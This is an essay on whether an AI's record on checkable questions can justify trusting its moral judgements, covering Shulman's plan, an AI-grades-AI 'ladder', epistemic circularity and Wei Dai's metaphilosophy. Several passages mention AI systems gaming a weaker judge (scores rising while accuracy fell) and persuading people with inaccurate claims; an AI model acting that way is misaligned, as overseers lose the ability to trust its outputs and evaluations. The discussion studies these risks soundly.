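When nobody can check a verdict, we can still ask how well the judge's method has worked on other questions. A patient who can't assess a surgeon's plan for her knee may trust it because his earlier knee operations went well, but she would be less sure if he had only operated on eyes.

Applied to AI and values, the argument goes like this:

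1. Collect several methods of reasoning.
2. Test each method on questions whose answers we can check.
3. Pick the method that does best.
4. Infer that it will also do well on value-laden questions.
5. Trust its answers to those questions.

Experiments with answer keys can support the argument up to step 3. Step 4 is a further assumption, because those experiments include no value-laden questions.

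The argument also assumes that value questions have correct answers that don't depend on an official's endorsement. If endorsement made an answer correct, a method's record on checkable questions would be irrelevant.

### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-run consequences of advanced AI, has proposed a plan of this kind. Bentham's Bulldog describes it in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein.)

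Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or broad approach to reasoning. One might weigh intuitions heavily, while another might favor simple theories even when they fit the data less closely. The AIs could also differ in whether they rely more on intuitions about particular cases or about general principles. The developers would see which AIs did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask those AIs the philosophical questions.

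Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to do philosophy. He gives "maybe 60% odds" that it is possible in principle to build AIs that answer the major moral questions correctly, whether by this plan or another. He thinks AIs that fell short would probably still get closer than people.

He has two doubts about the plan. Good reasoning about checkable questions may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, which might not be what ethics requires. And reasoning may not lead to the right moral view unless the AI starts with the right intuitions.

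He responds to the second doubt by arguing that superintelligent AIs would probably lack the biases that distort many human intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. He adds that if even this plan failed, it is hard to see what could assure us that an AI's philosophy was right.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected to this last point, arguing that if we know of differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects, we can try to adjust for them by careful reasoning instead of simply extrapolating from test scores. This seems right, although nobody can check the adjustments either.

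### Two methods with the same score

To assess the second doubt, suppose the council deciding about its night bus tests two AI systems on 1,000 questions whose answers it can check, such as how long taxis take to arrive when it rains. The systems follow the same rules of reasoning but start from different moral intuitions.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable questions answered correctly | 940 | 940 |
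| Forecast of regular passengers who can't book a taxi | 6% | 6% |
| Forecast saving per household | £4 a year | £4 a year |
| Starting intuition | A heavy loss to a few people outweighs small gains to many | Only the total of gains and losses matters |
| Is the taxi scheme fair? | No | Yes |

In this example, a system's score depends only on its rules of reasoning, while its verdict on fairness also depends on its starting moral intuitions. Choosing the system with the highest score can therefore select for better rules but not for better intuitions. Another million questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because each system's chance of answering them correctly would be the same whichever intuition was right.

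The test can still eliminate some bad moral judges. Suppose a third system thinks that stranding 600 passengers is hardly worse than stranding six, because it handles large numbers badly. It will probably make poor forecasts too, so the council will reject it. This supports what Bentham's Bulldog says about bias. But the test would not eliminate a system that counted perfectly and still thought that numbers hardly mattered.

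He also suggests mixing the views of the best AIs, and trusting different methods where they agree. The two systems in the table disagree, but suppose the council tested ten high-scoring systems and nine called the scheme fair. Their agreement would be good evidence only if the nine hadn't all picked up the same mistake from the same source.

Elsewhere in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to think they might have. In response to the worry that an AI unable to feel pain might not see why pain is bad, he says that AIs trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions. If so, AIs with very different epistemic constitutions could agree about fairness because they were trained on the same human writing.

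### The ladder plan

In the essay's other main plan, human philosophers first grade AIs on how well they do philosophy. Developers modify the AIs to earn better grades until the AIs are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on in an "escalating ladder".

This works only if a grader can recognise philosophy better than it could produce itself. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to do philosophy at his level. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this might stop being true at some level of ability, but would be a bit surprised if it stopped abruptly.

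One commenter replied that it wasn't at all obvious to begin with. In mathematics, checking is easier than discovering, and a proof can settle a dispute because anyone can check each step against agreed rules. Wei Dai argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument that settles every philosophical question. A reader who admires an argument may not have heard the objection that defeats it. We can compare a reader's opinion of Parfit with other readers' opinions, but we have no established correct answers to check it against.

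Graders are supposed to assess an AI's reasoning, not whether they agree with its conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog allows an exception for conclusions so wrong that the reasoning must have gone badly wrong, such as that the Earth is flat. On value questions, however, a grader has to use its own moral views to decide which conclusions are that wrong. His discussion on Forethought's podcast covered the risk that selecting against moral conclusions people find weird could lock in something mediocre. The host, Fin Moorhouse, was also sceptical that having AIs evaluate AIs in this way would work well enough.

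Greater skill at philosophy may also lead to more than one moral theory. The ideal Kantian philosopher, who puts duties first, might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, who puts overall welfare first. Bentham's Bulldog raises this possibility himself but thinks it far from obvious. He argues that a competent biologist can see that the theory of evolution is true, and that a competent enough philosopher can presumably see that certain moral theories are true. But biologists also had fossils and the results of breeding to study, so the comparison helps only if argument alone can establish a moral theory the way argument and evidence together established evolution.

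### A fuel gauge certified by its own readings

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel that shows how a track record can be worthless. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge but doesn't know if it is reliable, so she decides to find out. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. She does the same at half full and nearly empty. After many readings with no errors, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

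Vogel calls this bootstrapping. It is a bad test because a gauge stuck at "full" would also get a perfect score. Roxanne could test the gauge better at a petrol station. If her tank holds 50 litres and the gauge reads half full, filling the tank should take about 25 litres. If it takes 40, the gauge was wrong.

William Alston described the general problem earlier, in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He imagines someone who looks out of a kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. We could check this belief by looking for ourselves or asking another observer, but both rely on sense perception. We could install a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photographs. Even if we found that 97% of a large sample of such beliefs were true, we would have used our senses to find that out.

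Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary logical circularity because the conclusion, that perception is reliable, isn't one of the premises. The premises are particular facts about goldfinches and the like, but we have to trust perception to accept them. He calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He thinks memory and reasoning are probably basic too.

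Shulman's plan avoids bootstrapping because proofs and later events, which the AI doesn't control, show whether its answers to the test questions were right. The plan's weak point is the step from these checkable questions to questions about values. Similarly, if Roxanne tested the gauge on her petrol tank and then connected it to a different tank that nobody could open, she couldn't check whether it was still accurate.

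A good score on checkable questions doesn't settle whether a method can be trusted on value questions. Alston points out that the belief that there is a tree in front of you belongs to several types at once, such as beliefs about trees and beliefs about your surroundings, and each type may have a different degree of reliability. Similarly, a system that gets 940 questions right may be reliable only about taxis, about anything measurable, or about everything including fairness, and its score is consistent with all three.

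The ladder plan may involve bootstrapping from the second round of grading onwards. In the first round, human philosophers grade the AIs, and the AIs' faults don't affect the philosophers' standards. In the second, the AIs grade their successors. Philosophers can still check some of those grades, but the plan is meant to go beyond what they can judge. Beyond that point, the main evidence that each generation is better comes from the previous generation, and developers have trained the new one to satisfy those same graders.

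Suppose each round has a 5% chance of rewarding an attractive mistake, which the next generation learns and passes on. The chance that all ten rounds avoid this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The grades might look equally good in the other 40%, because AIs that have learned a mistake will give it good marks. Something similar happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a model to satisfy a weaker judge: the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

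Developers could make the ladder safer by planting errors in good philosophical papers, such as an invalid step in an argument or a misquoted opponent, and checking that each generation finds them. They couldn't test for false moral premises this way unless they already knew which moral premises were false.

### Whether people are in the same position

Bentham's Bulldog answers doubts about AI philosophy partly by pointing out that people know many things they can't verify. We know that stars still exist after they leave the visible universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with the appearance of great age. He thinks people have philosophical knowledge too. Evolution favoured ancestors who reproduced, not those who were good at philosophy, so philosophical ability can evidently develop as a by-product of general intelligence. It might develop the same way in AIs.

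This is also somewhat circular, since our evidence that people are good at philosophy comes from people doing philosophy. But we also rely on perception and memory when we check whether they are reliable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. If we can't check any of our basic faculties independently, it seems unfair to demand an independent check of an AI.

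If we must know that a source is reliable before it can give us knowledge, we can't know anything. To learn that a source is reliable, we need to know that some of its answers are true. We either learn this from the source itself or use a second source, whose reliability we must check with a third. Since we don't have infinitely many sources, we end up going in a circle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of the criterion.

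The reply therefore refutes the strictest version of the objection. A council can't reject an AI's moral judgement just because every check on it relies on some human faculty, since it would then have to reject the official's eyesight too.

But the reply doesn't give the council a reason to trust the AI. Alston held that a circular argument can justify believing that perception is reliable, if perception really is reliable. He admitted that this is "a stone instead of bread", because we could say the same of crystal balls. If gazing into them is reliable, a track record established by more gazing can show that it is. We wanted a way to tell the sources that deserve trust from those that don't. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting such arguments has worse consequences than even Alston thought.

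Perception also differs from Roxanne's gauge in that it can fail its own tests, whereas her test could never have gone against the gauge. Alston discusses the argument that people who rely on their senses make successful predictions, control events and generally agree with other observers. We learn of all these successes through the senses, so they don't provide an outside check. But the successes weren't guaranteed. If ice that looked thick kept breaking under people, they would learn to distrust how ice looks.

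Moral judgement is somewhere in between. People can notice their own contradictions, and new facts can change their minds. But if they are wrong about how much a cleaner's journey home matters, nothing may ever happen to reveal the mistake, the way falling through ice reveals that it was too thin.

Someone with a specific reason to doubt a source can't remove the doubt by consulting that source. If a mechanic tells Roxanne that gauges like hers often stick, another hundred readings from it shouldn't reassure her. The council has such reasons to doubt AI helpers, because training can reward them for pleasing a judge and they can persuade people with inaccurate claims. It has no similar reason to doubt the official's eyesight. It does have reasons to doubt her moral judgement, because people have often been biased or cruel, so she isn't a safe standard either. The same-position reply shows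 that the objection is general, but it doesn't make every source equally trustworthy.

Some people will say that moral judgement is a special case because moral facts are just facts about what we would value under ideal conditions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would make things easier for AI, since we can verify what people would care about in various circumstances. But we can verify this only for circumstances somebody can create, and nobody can give an official full information or guarantee that no one has manipulated her. His stronger reply is that nobody can verify the theory that moral facts depend on idealised attitudes. So anyone who adopts the endorsement definition as a theory of what makes moral answers correct is already trusting human judgement on an uncheckable question.

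A reader of the essay pointed out that we believe distant stars still exist after they go out of sight because of a theory of physics, not pure reflection. The theory is built on a great deal of evidence. It explains why the stars go out of sight and gives no reason for them to stop existing when they do. It covers both the stars we see and the ones we don't, so we can reason from one to the other. To do the same with values, we would need a theory of why methods that succeed at forecasting should also succeed at ethics.

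Ethics too sometimes advances through evidence, as the reader thought, such as when people learn that an animal can feel pain. But the two systems in the bus example already agree on all the evidence about the taxis.

### Wei Dai on metaphilosophy

Wei Dai, who devised the hash-function example, has argued for years that we need to better understand how philosophy works, a subject he calls metaphilosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. It may be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is painfully slow.

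He compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can keep revising its answer forever. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct. But somebody watching can't tell whether the answer on the screen is the last one. Philosophers are in a similar position, because a new argument might always change their minds.

One response is to train an AI to imitate human philosophers. Dai divides what they do into three parts:

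- They propose new ideas and arguments.
- They evaluate existing ones.
- They change how they do both of these things in response to past arguments.

An AI might learn to evaluate arguments fairly easily. But there are few examples of people producing new philosophical ideas, and nobody can observe the changes in how those people think. If developers trained an AI only to evaluate, then searched for the arguments it rated highest, Dai doesn't see how they could be confident of avoiding disaster. This is a problem for the ladder plan, which depends heavily on evaluation.

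A commenter proposed building better and better models of philosophy and checking them against each other and against "held-out human reasoning", meaning reasoning left out of the models' training data. It would be encouraging if the models kept agreeing as they improved, and also agreed with people who had reasoned in protected conditions. The models would count as agreeing if each rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous, even if the answers differed.

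This test has a real reference point, because the models can't influence reasoning that took place without them. It could expose a model that had drifted from how people think, but not a mistake that people make too. If most people forget about passengers without smartphones, a faithful model of their reasoning will also omit those passengers.

Dai's own worry was that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for, because nobody had yet realised they existed. He thought the proposal could work but was much riskier than two alternatives. One was to understand philosophy at least as well as we now understand mathematics and science. The other was to put some of the best philosophers and AI researchers in a safe place with no time pressure and let them decide what to delegate. The second alternative still relies on human judgement, but it removes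 the AI's influence.

In replies to Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), one person argued that people reason badly about abstract matters without regular feedback from reality, and that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Dai agreed that the second claim might be true and wished more people would study it. If it is true, a method's success on checkable questions can't show that it is the correct way to do philosophy.

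In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before we can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If it does lag, step 4 of the track-record argument fails. One practical reason to expect a lag is that developers can reward correct code automatically but have no comparable way to reward correct philosophy.

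Dai has written that we probably need much more time. Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that at least one of the serious risks from AI other than a takeover will probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. Dai has also suggested that a first pause could last until developers know how to build aligned, philosophically competent AIs. Somebody would then have to decide when the developers had succeeded, which is as hard as deciding when to trust the top of the ladder.

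### Settled moral questions as a test

One improvement suggested in the discussion of Shulman's plan on Forethought's newsletter is that the test could include uncheckable questions whose answers we are already confident about, as well as mathematics and forecasts. For values, these might include whether slavery is wrong and whether it is bad to cause intense pain for no reason.

Such questions are useful because people can settle the answers before any helper gets involved, so the answers depend on human judgement but not on the helper. If an official who has always condemned slavery starts to defend it after a month with her AI helper, the council has a strong reason to examine the helper.

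These questions are harder to use for choosing between AI systems. Both systems in the bus example would condemn slavery, since it involves terrible losses for the people enslaved and also makes the total worse. Most serious moral theories agree on the clearest cases, which is partly why we consider those cases settled. People still dispute most of the questions that would separate the two systems.

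The answers are also hard to hide. An AI trained on modern writing has read many condemnations of slavery, so it could give the right answer without being able to work it out. Developers could train a model only on texts from a time when most people accepted slavery, then see whether it reached the modern view. But those texts could still include the answer, because some people were writing against slavery then too.

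Finally, somebody has to decide which questions are settled. The same commenter who wanted to adjust for differences between subjects also thought that relying on "right answer labels" avoided the question of how to assign them. They wanted people to also ask whether an AI's basic philosophical norms were plausible in themselves. That would be useful, but a human would have to judge what is plausible.

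Mistaken labels do the most harm when developers pick the system with the highest score. Suppose a panel labels 100 moral questions and gets five of them wrong. A system with perfect moral judgement will score 95, while one that always gives the panel's answer will score 100 and be chosen. A panel from a society that accepted slavery might have made this sort of error and marked down a system for saying that slavery was wrong.

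The council could reduce this risk by including only questions on which people from very different moral traditions agree, though this wouldn't eliminate it, because many traditions once accepted slavery. It could also set a pass mark instead of choosing the system with the top score. With a pass mark of 90, both the perfect system and the imitator would pass, and the council would still reject a system that approved of cruelty.
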